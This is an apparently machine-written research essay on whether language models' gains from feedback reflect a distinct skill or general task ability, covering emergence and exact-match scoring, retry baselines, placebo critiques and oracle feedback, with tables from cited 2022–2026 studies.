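One task is also a narrow measure of capability. Researchers can instead look for a general factor, a single underlying score that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between models on many benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a public leaderboard from July 2026. One component accounted for 79.4% of the variation among the 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, but it used data from the same leaderboard operator, so the two results aren't fully independent. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) used a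 different collection of results and found that a single factor explained almost 70%.

General ability is also related to model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an earlier analysis of 29 models in which the most important factor, comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

Gains from feedback might well follow the single score that captures so much of the difference between models, but Zhu's analysis can't show whether they do, because none of its twelve benchmarks measures those gains. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a common creativity factor across 83 models, and the factor remained after the part that a separate reasoning test could predict was removed. The same test could be applied to gains on several feedback tasks. If those gains were no longer correlated once general ability was removed,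 the case for a separate skill would be much weaker.

A large general factor doesn't settle whether the ability to use feedback is distinct from general task ability. Zhu asked whether four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use measure something distinct, and got different answers from two reasonable tests. The four benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own, but several factors together predicted their scores slightly better than a single index did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best. Tests of feedback use could give similarly mixed results.

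### Deciding what counts as base capability

The main objection to the base-capability view is that it can become impossible to refute. To use a critique, a model has to read it, locate the faulty part of its answer, and edit that part without damaging the rest. A defender can call these steps reading comprehension, debugging and editing, and count them all as base capability. When Qwen3 Coder Flash failed to rename a function after seeing the error, the defender would say that it was just bad at programming. If every step counts as base capability, no experiment could reveal a separate skill at using feedback.

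Researchers can answer this objection by defining task ability as performance without feedback before they look at the results. Reading and editing skills then count only as far as they affect that performance, so the results could refute the view.

But a single first score isn't enough to measure that performance. Suppose one model finds the approach 80% of the time and executes it correctly 30% of the time, while another finds it 30% of the time and executes it correctly 80% of the time. Both start at 24%. When a perfect teacher supplies the approach, the first rises to 30% and the second to 80%, although they read the feedback equally well. If the first model found the approach 90% of the time, it would start ahead, at 27%, and still finish far behind. This argument is the best answer that defenders of the base-capability view have to the dissociations between first scores and gains.

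A model can also have knowledge that its first score doesn't reflect at all. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on invented facts and found that the models learned to recognize a correct statement before they could produce the answer. Two models that both score zero might therefore be at different stages of learning the same thing.

An experimenter could address the approach-and-execution problem by measuring execution separately, without feedback. In one group of runs, each model would get an outline of the solution before its first attempt. In another, the model would first fail and then get a critique containing the same outline. If only base capability matters, accuracy on the same problems should be about equal in the two conditions. A model that does worse after the critique has trouble with something specific to revision, such as connecting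 the advice to its own work or abandoning its old answer.

Even then, the experimenter would have to decide how to handle conversation length. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) found that models became worse at acting on feedback over successive turns of a logic puzzle, and controlled experiments indicated that the accumulating dialogue was part of the cause. Putting the failed attempt and the critique into a single new prompt would reduce this problem.

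Researchers should also decide in advance how large a difference must be to count as meaningful. Zhu predicted that adjusting for release date would lower the general factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. It fell by 14.9 points, and Zhu recorded the prediction as not met.

Under this definition, the copying that Yen and colleagues observed is the hardest behavior for the base-capability view to explain, because a model can't make that mistake on its first attempt, when it has nothing to copy.

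## The view that the threshold comes from the scoring rule

On the scoring-artefact view, the jump in the 2022 results comes from exact-match scoring. This view rests on an argument that Schaeffer and colleagues made about emergent abilities in general. They try to explain why such abilities seem to appear suddenly, and at model sizes nobody can predict, without assuming any sudden change inside the models.

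### From a smooth loss to a sudden jump

Their derivation starts with the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a model that was certain of the right token has a loss of 0. Average loss usually falls smoothly, along a power law, as developers train larger models. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore suppose that a model with N parameters has a per-token loss of

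loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability of getting one token right:

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

This probability climbs smoothly toward 1. Now suppose that the target has L tokens, that exact match requires all of them, and that an error on one token makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. Then

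accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α)

The alternative score is token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the target. It is roughly L × (1 − p(N)), the expected number of wrong tokens. Doubling the target's length roughly doubles the edit distance but squares the accuracy.

A hypothetical family of models illustrates the effect. Its per-token loss on a 20-token target is 0.4 at 1 billion parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size.

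| Parameters | Per-token loss | One token correct | All 20 tokens correct | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.4 | 67.0% | 0.03% | 6.6 |
| 10B | 0.2 | 81.9% | 1.8% | 3.6 |
| 100B | 0.1 | 90.5% | 13.5% | 1.9 |
| 1,000B | 0.05 | 95.1% | 36.8% | 1.0 |

The number of wrong tokens falls most among the smallest models, where exact match barely changes. Judged by exact match alone, the ability would seem to appear somewhere between 10 and 100 billion parameters.

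Schaeffer and colleagues blame false jumps mainly on such metrics, but also on two sampling problems. First, a small test set can't detect rare successes. On 1,000 items, the 1B model above would most likely score zero, and a reader would conclude that it lacked the ability. Second, researchers tend to test few large models, so the steep part of the curve may rest on one or two points. The word-removal test had enough items to detect rare successes, but it used exact match and included no model between 6.7B and 175B parameters.

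### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Scoring by edit distance made performance improve smoothly with scale. A second analysis kept exact match but used more test questions. Every model then scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the target got longer, as the formula predicts. This second result is more persuasive because a lenient score can't explain it. The small models could sometimes answer correctly, but the earlier tests had too few questions to detect this.

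They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which other researchers had reported many emergent abilities. Of the 39 metrics they examined, at most five showed any sign of emergence. In a list annotated by hand by Jason Wei, the first author of *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, over 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. The 92% would be less impressive if most of the tasks used those two metrics anyway, so it should be compared with how common they are.

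"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports a more direct check on LaMDA, a family of Google models. On tasks where LaMDA seemed to show emergence under the multiple-choice grade metric, the jumps in performance disappeared when the metric was changed to the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities a model assigns.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, larger networks seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. This shows that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself, but not that every jump has this cause, and they explicitly allow that some may be real.

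### The word-removal scores, converted to tokens

If an exact-match score is p^L, we can recover p by taking the Lth root of the score. The table shows the resulting values of p for the 2022 results of Scheurer and colleagues, assuming that every target had 20 tokens.

| Models | Measure | about 350M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Exact match | 1.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 38.5% |
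| GPT-3 | Implied success per token | 79.4% | 79.8% | 88.5% | 95.3% |
| GPT-3 | Implied wrong tokens out of 20 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| InstructGPT | Exact match | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 35.6% |
| InstructGPT | Implied success per token | 81.3% | 83.2% | 86.4% | 95.0% |
| InstructGPT | Implied wrong tokens out of 20 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

The conversion shrinks the gap between the two largest GPT-3 models from nearly 30 points to about 7. The two smallest models remain level, so the converted scores don't rise steadily with model size. The InstructGPT row comes closer to a steady rise, with gains at every step.

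This is a reconstruction, not a new measurement. Taking the 20th root compresses scores between 1% and 40% into a range of about 79% to 96%, whatever caused the original differences. The smaller jump therefore shows that gradual improvement could have produced the 2022 scores, but not that it did.

Under the power law, the negative logarithm of accuracy should shrink by the same factor for every tenfold increase in model size, whatever the assumed length. For GPT-3, it shrinks by 58% per tenfold increase between 1.3B and 6.7B and by 48% between 6.7B and 175B, which fits a single curve tolerably well. Between 350M and 1.3B, it shrinks by less than 4%. If it had roughly halved there too, the smallest model would have solved about 2 of the roughly 1,350 items, but it solved about 14. The anomaly may therefore be the smallest model's high score, and some of it may be noise, since the 350M and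 1.3B models were further apart in the team's 2023 repeat.

The 20-token assumption also needs correcting because target length varied. The target was about five tokens (" such a nice person.") when the prompt listed every insult in the sentence, and probably around 40 when nine insults remained. With a 79.4% chance of matching each token, the 350M model would match a five-token target 32% of the time. It would then get about 47 of the 150 shortest items right, more than three times as many as it got right on the whole test.

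A better estimate uses the real mix of items. If each target has five tokens plus about four for every insult left in, the average length is 21, and the GPT-3 scores imply per-token success of about 60%, 61%, 83% and 95%. The largest increase now comes at a smaller model size, between 1.3B and 6.7B, and the two smallest models are still level.

This view also predicts that about 12 of the smallest model's 14 or so successes come from the 150 shortest items, where a model could reach the target without reading which insults the prompt named. The largest model should match about 77% of the shortest targets and 12% of the longest. Anyone with the old outputs could check these predictions by sorting them by length.

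### Tokens do not fail independently

The conversion also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every token. Schaeffer and colleagues say that neither is true but defend the formula as an approximation that gives curves of the right shape. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) treats the power formula as naive. In its account, a model outputs a wrong token when an accumulated internal error crosses a threshold, and the size of that error depends on the task's length.

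*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) offers a simple correction. It divides a text into a few key tokens, which carry most of the risk, and a majority that the model rarely gets wrong. With k key tokens among n, the chance of a perfect output is

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. This seems a good description of word removal, since most of the target is copying and the difficult moments come where an insult has to go and the grammar has to change. Suppose that 3 of 20 tokens are key and that every model gets the others right 99.5% of the time. The GPT-3 scores then imply success on the key tokens of about 22%, 23%, 46% and 75%. The gap between the two largest models is back to 29 points, as wide as it was under exact match.

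How far the jump shrinks depends on how many of the tokens were hard, which the published scores don't show. Success on one step can also make success on the next more likely. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams completed a wire-cutting task 79% of the time when it required one cut. If cuts were independent, teams would complete the five-cut task 31% of the time, but they completed it 52% of the time, since a team that gets through the first cut can reuse its method.

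### Jumps under continuous scores

Continuous scores don't always remove jumps in performance, so scoring rules can't be the cause of every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared them by their loss during training instead of by size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well regardless of size, and on eight of twelve benchmarks performance improved from the start as the loss fell.

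The other four tasks were two examinations, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and a set of grade-school word problems in both languages. On these, the models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve. The team also scored the examinations with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the turning point remained.

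They also have an answer to the LaMDA result. With four options, a model that knows nothing gets its best Brier score, 0.75, by giving each option a probability of 25%. A model can therefore improve its score for a long time just by becoming less confident in wrong answers. Du and colleagues found this happening before the turning point, when their models' scores improved but were still no better than guessing. The probability of the correct answer can mislead in a similar way if the wrong answers become more probable too.

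In their results, performance is flat at first and then climbs gradually, which is better evidence for a threshold than for a leap. The continuous check also covers only multiple-choice questions, whereas the word-removal task requires a model to write a whole sentence, where errors can compound.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a different source of jumps. Researchers usually train one model at each size, but this team trained 200 small models at each size, identical except for the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models succeeding and others failing badly.

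As the models grew, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see either a sudden jump or a fairly straight line, depending on luck.

To check whether exact match had created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the highest loss on any token in the answer. This score is continuous but, like exact match, it penalizes a sum for a single bad token. The two clusters remained. Two clusters also appeared when the team reset the last layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter language model and retrained it, 80 times, on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. Runs in one cluster scored near 0%, and runs in the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. Every run of a 1.5-billion-parameter version reached the upper cluster.

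The low cluster had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the split reflected the ability to produce that format more than it reflected knowledge. Something similar could have happened in 2022, when the prompt ended with "You are" and the model had to infer that it should continue with the cleaned-up sentence. Each size of GPT-3 was also trained only once, so the published curve shows just one of the outcomes that different seeds could have produced.

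The clearest case against compounding comes from tasks with a one-token answer, because compounding requires several tokens. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence it had already seen once. The probability of the correct token stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. Larger models made this jump earlier on average and more reliably.

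The team also found that the models had learned new attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a model draws on. These patterns were suited to finding the previous occurrence of the same text and copying what followed it. When the researchers transplanted them into the version saved just before the jump, most of the new ability appeared. This mechanism is relevant to word removal, which also depends on copying. But the models had at most 410 million parameters, and all ten runs at 160 million had already learned the repetition task. So only a much harder form of copying could explain a change between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

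None of these experiments gave a model feedback. They show that real jumps happen, so it is unsafe to assume that the 2022 jump was false, but they aren't evidence that it was real. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, similarly concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases of emergence, that other transitions show up directly in continuous scores, and that researchers still can't say which changes in behavior reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

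Smooth improvement on one score doesn't make the other score predictable either. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that nobody had yet used smooth scores from small models to forecast when exact match would rise sharply. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported a related objection from the computer scientist Tianshi Li, that the argument doesn't let anyone predict which metrics will jump, or when. Later work has made some progress. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that can measure very low success rates and makes the chance of solving a task predictable from small models. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, explains that the problem is still hard for multiple-choice tests because each step in converting probabilities into a final grade weakens the connection with model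 size.

### Partial credit for revisions

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises anyone who claims emergence to try a continuous score, vary the prompts and separate easy items from hard ones. A continuous score is hard to choose for revisions because a revision starts from a text that may already be nearly right.

Edit distance has this problem in the word-removal task. If a sentence contains ten insults and the prompt names one, a model that ignores the prompt and copies the sentence will differ from the target by only about four tokens in 40. It would get about 90% of the credit for doing nothing. An easy repair is to measure progress from the unchanged text:

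progress = 1 − (distance from revision to target) / (distance from original to target)

An unchanged copy now scores 0 and a perfect revision scores 1. This score can still be unfair to a model that follows the request literally. In the "jerk" example, the original is five edits from the target if each word and punctuation mark counts as a token. Deleting only "jerk", as the critique asked, leaves four edits and scores 0.2. With real critiques, edit distance also penalizes good revisions that use different words from the target.

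A second option is to measure the probability the model assigns to the target revision. This can detect a slight tendency toward the target even in a model that never produces it. But it requires token probabilities, which companies often withhold. It also scores each token as if everything before it were correct, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. And larger models will assign a higher probability to almost any well-formed sentence, with or without a critique.

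Comparing two critiques would largely solve that last problem. The experimenter could take the target's log-probability when the prompt names "jerk" and subtract its log-probability when the prompt names "idiot". General fluency should mostly cancel out. If even the 350M model showed a reliable difference, it would be responding to the content of the request, whatever its exact-match score.

The third score is the share of the critique's points that the revision addresses. It suits open-ended writing, where no single target exists. Scheurer and colleagues used a version of it for their 175B model's summaries. One of them judged that 72% of the revisions written with feedback addressed at least one of its points, compared with 15% of those written without it. The comparison slightly favors the revisions written with feedback, because the researchers had picked each of those from 20 candidates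 for its similarity to the feedback.

*RefineBench*, by Lee and colleagues, includes a useful control: a setting in which the feedback lists only some of the checklist items that the answer should satisfy, and the model has to work out the rest. If a revision fixes the listed items much more often than equally hard unlisted ones, the feedback is the likely reason. Counting fixed items still misses damage elsewhere in the text unless the checklist covers it, and it treats a trivial correction as equal to a major one. The count is also only partly continuous, since each item is marked yes or no.

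### A smooth curve of what?

Even a smooth curve wouldn't show which ability was growing, because p in Schaeffer and colleagues' formula depends on everything that goes into producing the next token, including understanding the request, copying and punctuation.

Two hypothetical explanations fit the GPT-3 scores equally well. Suppose the 20-token target requires one decision to drop the named insult and 19 tokens of ordinary editing. In the first explanation, only base capability improves with scale. Every model drops the right word 90% of the time, and accuracy on each of the other tokens rises from 79% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. In the second, every model edits with 98% accuracy per token, and only the use of feedback improves, with success in dropping the right word rising from 1.5% to 57%.

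Another argument for keeping exact match is Wei's point that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is no use to them. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) makes a comparison with an athlete learning to jump a one-meter hurdle, whose jumps get higher gradually but whose chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks require getting several steps right in a row, and we may not know what the steps are until someone has solved the task.

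The same thing happens when people give a model several requests at once. *SWE-IF* (2025) tested models on coding tasks with added instructions. With three or more instructions, most of the advanced models satisfied all of them less than half the time, even though each one was manageable on its own. A programmer who needs every requested change may find a model that makes two out of three little better than one that makes none.

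Such a practical threshold is real, but the model size at which it falls depends on how long the revision is and how many mistakes the user can tolerate. With 95.3% accuracy per token, a model would get a five-token revision entirely right 79% of the time, a 20-token revision 38.5% of the time and a 40-token revision only 15% of the time. Scheurer and colleagues wanted better summaries, which can be useful without matching any particular wording, so exact match was a stricter test than they needed.

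## Do larger models still gain more once retries are subtracted?

Even with a better scoring rule, more capable models may appear to use feedback better simply because they benefit more from another attempt at the task. Subtracting a retry baseline is one way to check for this.

### What another attempt is worth

Chance alone can favor the more capable model. Suppose three models solve a hard problem 0.2%, 2% and 10% of the time, and each gets ten independent attempts. Their success rates rise to 2%, 18% and 65%. On a graph of gains, the weakest model would seem unable to learn and the strongest very good at it, although nobody has told any of them anything. (Real retries help less than this, because a model that misses a problem once is likely to miss it again.)

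A retry also gives a model more space to work, so if it ran out halfway through a proof, it can read what it wrote and continue. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, saving the model's progress and prompting it again was enough for both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro to reach their best scores. Other retries only fix the format, for example when the grader missed a correct answer because it wasn't in the required box.

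The request to revise can also be a hint that the answer was wrong, and how much that hint helps varies a lot. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters revised its answer correctly only about 2% of the time when told just whether it was right or wrong, compared with 36% when given a step-by-step critique. The same kind of hint helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 far more in Yen and colleagues' experiment.

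A fair retry baseline should therefore match the feedback run in everything except the content of the critique. In both runs, the model should get the same number of attempts, have the same access to its failed answer, be told that it failed, and have about as many tokens for reasoning, counting any the critic used. Both runs should also start from the same first attempts, which an experimenter can easily arrange by collecting them once and copying every failure into both runs.

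### Ten attempts with and without a teacher

Cupiał and colleagues compared their retry baseline with runs in which the student wrote its own critique and runs in which another model was the teacher. The table gives mean accuracy after ten attempts.

| Task | Unguided revision | Self-written feedback | Average of 13 teachers | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 43.9% | 48.6% | 52.1% | 60.5% |
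| Codeforces | 52.8% | 57.0% | 60.4% | 68.7% |
| BBEH Linguini | 12.0% | 12.6% | 14.4% | 21.6% |
| ARC-AGI1 | 18.2% | 26.9% | 27.8% | 33.2% |

Unguided revision produced between 43% and 56% of the gain that students made with their best teachers, depending on the task. Without this unguided baseline, that share would have counted as learning from feedback.

The last column overstates the benefit of feedback, because it uses teachers chosen after the results were known. Feedback from the best teacher adds 10 to 17 points to unguided revision, compared with 2 to 10 points when averaged across teachers. But that average includes critiques from a model with 1 billion parameters, so it probably understates what good feedback can do.

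Self-written feedback shows how hard it is to keep computation equal. On Omni-MATH, a student that critiques its own work gets no outside information, yet Qwen3.5-9B reached 62.9% with its own critiques and only 34.4% with unguided revision. A likely reason is that the critique came with its own allowance of 8,192 tokens, in which the model could keep working on the problem. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with its own critiques (61.5%) than with unguided revision (67.8%).

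Gemma4-31B's first scores on ARC-AGI1 also distort the comparison, because they were about 10% in the baseline run and 53% in the feedback runs. Feedback from its best teacher added 54 points over the baseline if we compare final scores, but 11 if we compare gains. This one model accounts for almost half of the 8.7 points by which self-written feedback beat unguided revision on that task.

To see how the gain changes with model size, we can subtract each student's baseline from its score with its best teacher. The next table gives the differences in points, from the smallest model in each family to the largest.

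| Students | Omni-MATH | Codeforces | BBEH Linguini | ARC-AGI1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, 3B, 8B | 17, 24, 27 | 20, 23, 31 | 2, 8, 14 | 1, 4, 7 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, 4B, 9B, 27B | 19, 25, 34, 11 | 22, 11, 12, 15 | 5, 8, 11, 12 | 6, 14, 11, 39 |
| Gemma4 E2B, E4B, 26B, 31B | 17, 10, 18, 7 | 18, 14, 11, 9 | 9, 8, 16, 12 | 11, 12, 17, 54 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, 120B | 5, 2 | 12, 9 | 12, 9 | 9, about 10 |

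(The ARC-AGI1 figure for GPT-OSS-120B is an inference from the task averages, and the 54 for Gemma4-31B is the doubtful one.)

Larger models do not always gain more. Larger Llama models do on every task, and larger Qwen models broadly do on the two hardest, but on Codeforces the Gemma models gain less with each step up in size. With its best teacher, Qwen3.5-27B gained 59 points on Omni-MATH, more than any other student, but it gained almost 50 from unguided revision.

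Two factors other than skill with feedback lower the larger models' figures on Omni-MATH. First, nine of the thirteen students finish between 65% and 73% with their best teacher, as if they were all approaching the same ceiling, so a student with a high retry score can't gain much more from feedback. Second, the larger students lacked a much stronger teacher. Gemma4-26B was the best teacher for all three Llama models and was far better at math than any of them, while Qwen3.5-27B's best teacher was itself. Feedback-specific gain depends partly on how much knowledge the teacher has that the student lacks, and that difference is usually smaller for larger students.

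### Planted errors and real complaints

In their planted-error experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave every model the same starting text. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 hard questions and had Gemini 3 Flash insert errors into each one in four ways: reversing a cause and its effect, leaving out something crucial, swapping one name or number for another, or reversing a piece of logic. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short complaint about each error in the style of a hurried user.

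Each model revised the spoiled answers with and without the complaints, and the team repeated the comparison on 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

| Model | Errors | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Planted | 42.7% | 77.9% | 35.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real complaints | 70% | 89% | 19 points |
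| Qwen3-8B | Real complaints | 26% | 53% | 27 points |

The smaller model gained more points in both settings, though the order reverses if we divide each gain by the share of errors left to fix. (For Qwen3-8B on planted errors, the detailed tables have 49.2% and 80.8%, a difference of 31.6 points, which doesn't change the picture.)

The model without feedback got no hint that anything was wrong, so some of the difference comes from the hint itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured this on a smaller sample with complaints as bare as "Nope." These raised Qwen3-8B's repair rate by 10.3 points and Gemini's by 3.4, about a third of the full effect in each case. Complaints that named the problem but not the solution raised the rates by 16.7 and 6.3 points. The smaller model therefore gained more from both the hint and the content of the complaint.

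Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the error. Human annotators checked 110 of its verdicts on planted errors and 65 on real complaints. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real complaints, so I would put little weight on the real-complaint results.

 The judge also asked whether a revision answered a complaint that one of the two versions had never seen.

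The comparison includes only two main models, which differ in developer and training as well as size. Gemini 3 Flash also planted the errors itself, which may have made them easier for it to find. A smaller trial tested a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, on about 400 planted errors. Without feedback it fixed 48.5%, almost the same as Qwen3-8B in the detailed tables, so it had about as much room to improve. Feedback raised this to only 54.7%, a gain of 6 points compared with 32 for Qwen3-8B, even though GPT-OSS-20B has more than twice as many parameters.

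### Two comparisons from 2022

In an early comparison of revision with and without critiques, Saunders and colleagues trained five models to summarize passages, criticize the summaries and revise them. Each model worked from its own critiques. The larger models revised better with a critique than without one only when they wrote several critiques and used the one they rated most helpful. Even then, writing eight revisions without critiques and keeping the best may have worked better for a similar amount of computation.

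The smaller models did especially badly with critiques when they had to accept the revision instead of keeping their original answer. They may have been poor at using feedback, or they may have been following bad advice, since they also wrote less helpful critiques than the larger models did.

*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports the opposite result, with an explicit critique step helping the smallest model most. That model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0% to 6.7% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 55.6% to 58.0% on MATH-500. The AIME has 30 problems, so the gain there is two more correct answers.

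In the other early comparison, Scheurer and colleagues had a 175B model revise summaries and counted the points it addressed (72% with feedback, 15% without). This baseline is also flawed, because without feedback the model often returned the summary unchanged. The 15% therefore partly measures a failure to try again.

Feedback also helped most when the original summary was poor. When human judges had ranked the original fourth out of five, revisions with feedback beat it 83% of the time, compared with 49% for revisions without feedback. When the original had ranked second, revisions with feedback beat it only 8% of the time, compared with 31% without. Some of that reversal arises because unchanged copies of the original counted as ties, worth half a win each. Every revision came from a 175B model, so the experiment can't show how the effect of feedback changes with model size.

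### Stricter controls

A retry baseline can't rule out that any extra text in the prompt would have helped. Some experimenters test for this with placebo critiques, such as the shuffled ones that Chen and colleagues gave their 6.1B programming model.

In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) ran a more elaborate version with three programming models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The test covered 290 cases in which a model had already failed a task eight times. The model then got four more attempts under each of five conditions.

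| Added to the task description | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| The failed code and the tests it failed | 26 |
| The failed tests only | 15 |
| The failed code and generic advice | 11 |
| The failed code only | 8 |

The generic advice, which serves as the placebo, came with the same kind of failed code as the real test results and matched them in layout and number of bullet points, but the real results led to more than twice as many solutions. Even the 0.5B model solved 9 of its 100 cases with real results and 2 with the placebo. So very small models can use the content of feedback, although the advantage reversed in a separate sample of 60 cases.

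Whether this feedback looks useful depends on the baseline. It added 18 solutions compared with showing the failed code alone, but none compared with starting afresh. Seeing their own failed code seems to have hurt these models, and the test results seem to have offset the harm. The placebo result in *Feedback That Backfires* is consistent with this. Replacing an agent's own failed call with a different failed call removed most of the increase in its tendency to repeat itself.

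A placebo can also show when feedback changes performance for reasons unrelated to its content. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), two Qwen models wrote inputs to expose faults in programs and received feedback on which inputs had caught which faults. The placebo feedback scrambled those matches but kept the general information about progress. Compared with no feedback, the placebo lowered one model's detection rate by 6.2 points and raised the other's by 3.2. With real feedback, each model's rate was within half a point of its placebo rate. Comparing real feedback only with no feedback would have suggested that one model used feedback well and the other used it badly, although neither measurably used the details. The researchers added this analysis after seeing earlier results, so it needs repeating.

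In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) applied a similar control to training. They credit their gains to specific and relevant critiques, but their trained models answer without seeing a critique, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can use one. None of these placebo studies compares small models with very large ones, so they can't show whether larger models gain more from feedback.

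Another control is to give every model the same starting text and feedback of the same quality. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set tasks such as writing a passage with an exact number of words while keeping certain phrases. After each of up to eight revisions, a program listed every remaining fault. Starting from the same drafts, all written by Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B met the requirements 85% of the time and Qwen3-14B itself 16%.

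Within the Qwen3 family, final success on these length tasks rose with size, from 1.5% at 1.7 billion parameters to 30% at 32 billion. But Jiang, Liu and colleagues found that larger models' single edits weren't consistently closer to the requested change. The 32B model could cut too many words when asked to shorten a text and add too few when asked to lengthen it. The study didn't include a run without feedback, so some of the rise in final success may come from better first drafts or lucky retries.

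### How the three views fare

The base-capability view has the most support. If larger models are just better at the task, much of their advantage should disappear when the baseline is subtracted, and on Omni-MATH and Codeforces it does. A student's retry score also closely predicts its final score with its best teacher. Across the thirteen students in Cupiał and colleagues, a linear fit on the retry score accounts for 98% of the variation in final scores on Codeforces, 92% on Linguini and 79% on Omni-MATH. On Codeforces, first-attempt accuracy accounts for only 74%. A close fit is easier to get because these students range from very weak to very strong, but the comparison suggests that first-attempt accuracy was a poor measure of what they could do.

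The results no longer support the separate-skill view's claim that the skill grows steadily with size. There is still some good evidence that the skill exists, because a few models that score similarly without critiques score differently with critiques. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B did so on planted errors. In Yen and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 were about level when they learned only that their code had failed, but more than 30 points apart when they saw the failed tests. Llama 3.1 8B may be another example. On Codeforces it finished about 8 points above the linear fit, further than any other student, and it was also the best of the twelve locally run models in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ahead of several larger ones.

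Subtracting the retry baseline doesn't test the scoring-artefact view, since the feedback and retry runs use the same all-or-nothing score. But the results are evidence against any fixed model size at which the ability to use feedback appears. With its best teacher, the 1B Llama model beat its retry baseline by 17 points on olympiad mathematics and 20 on programming, but by only 2 on the language puzzles and 1 on ARC-AGI1, where every cell of every grid has to be right. Someone who tested it only on ARC-AGI1 would have concluded that a model of that size can't use feedback.

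## What near-perfect feedback reveals

Retry baselines control for the benefit of another attempt, but students can still differ in the quality of the advice they get. A strong student may have no teacher that knows more than it does, and its mistakes may be harder to spot. Oracle feedback, which comes from a teacher that has the answer, is meant to hold the quality of advice constant. If every student gets the best possible critiques, differences in critique quality can't explain differences in gains.

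Having the answer doesn't guarantee a good critique, though. The teacher still has to find where the student went wrong and explain it clearly, without revealing the answer, which the student could just copy.

### How much a critique gives away

Suppose a student has to solve 3(x − 4) = 18 and writes 3x − 4 = 18 as the next line. A teacher could reply in several ways.

| Critique | What it supplies | What the student still has to do |
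|---|---|---|
| "Your answer is wrong." | A verdict | Find the mistake, correct it and finish |
| "The mistake is in your first step." | A location | Work out what is wrong there, correct it and finish |
| "You multiplied the x by 3 but not the 4." | An explanation | Write the correct line and finish |
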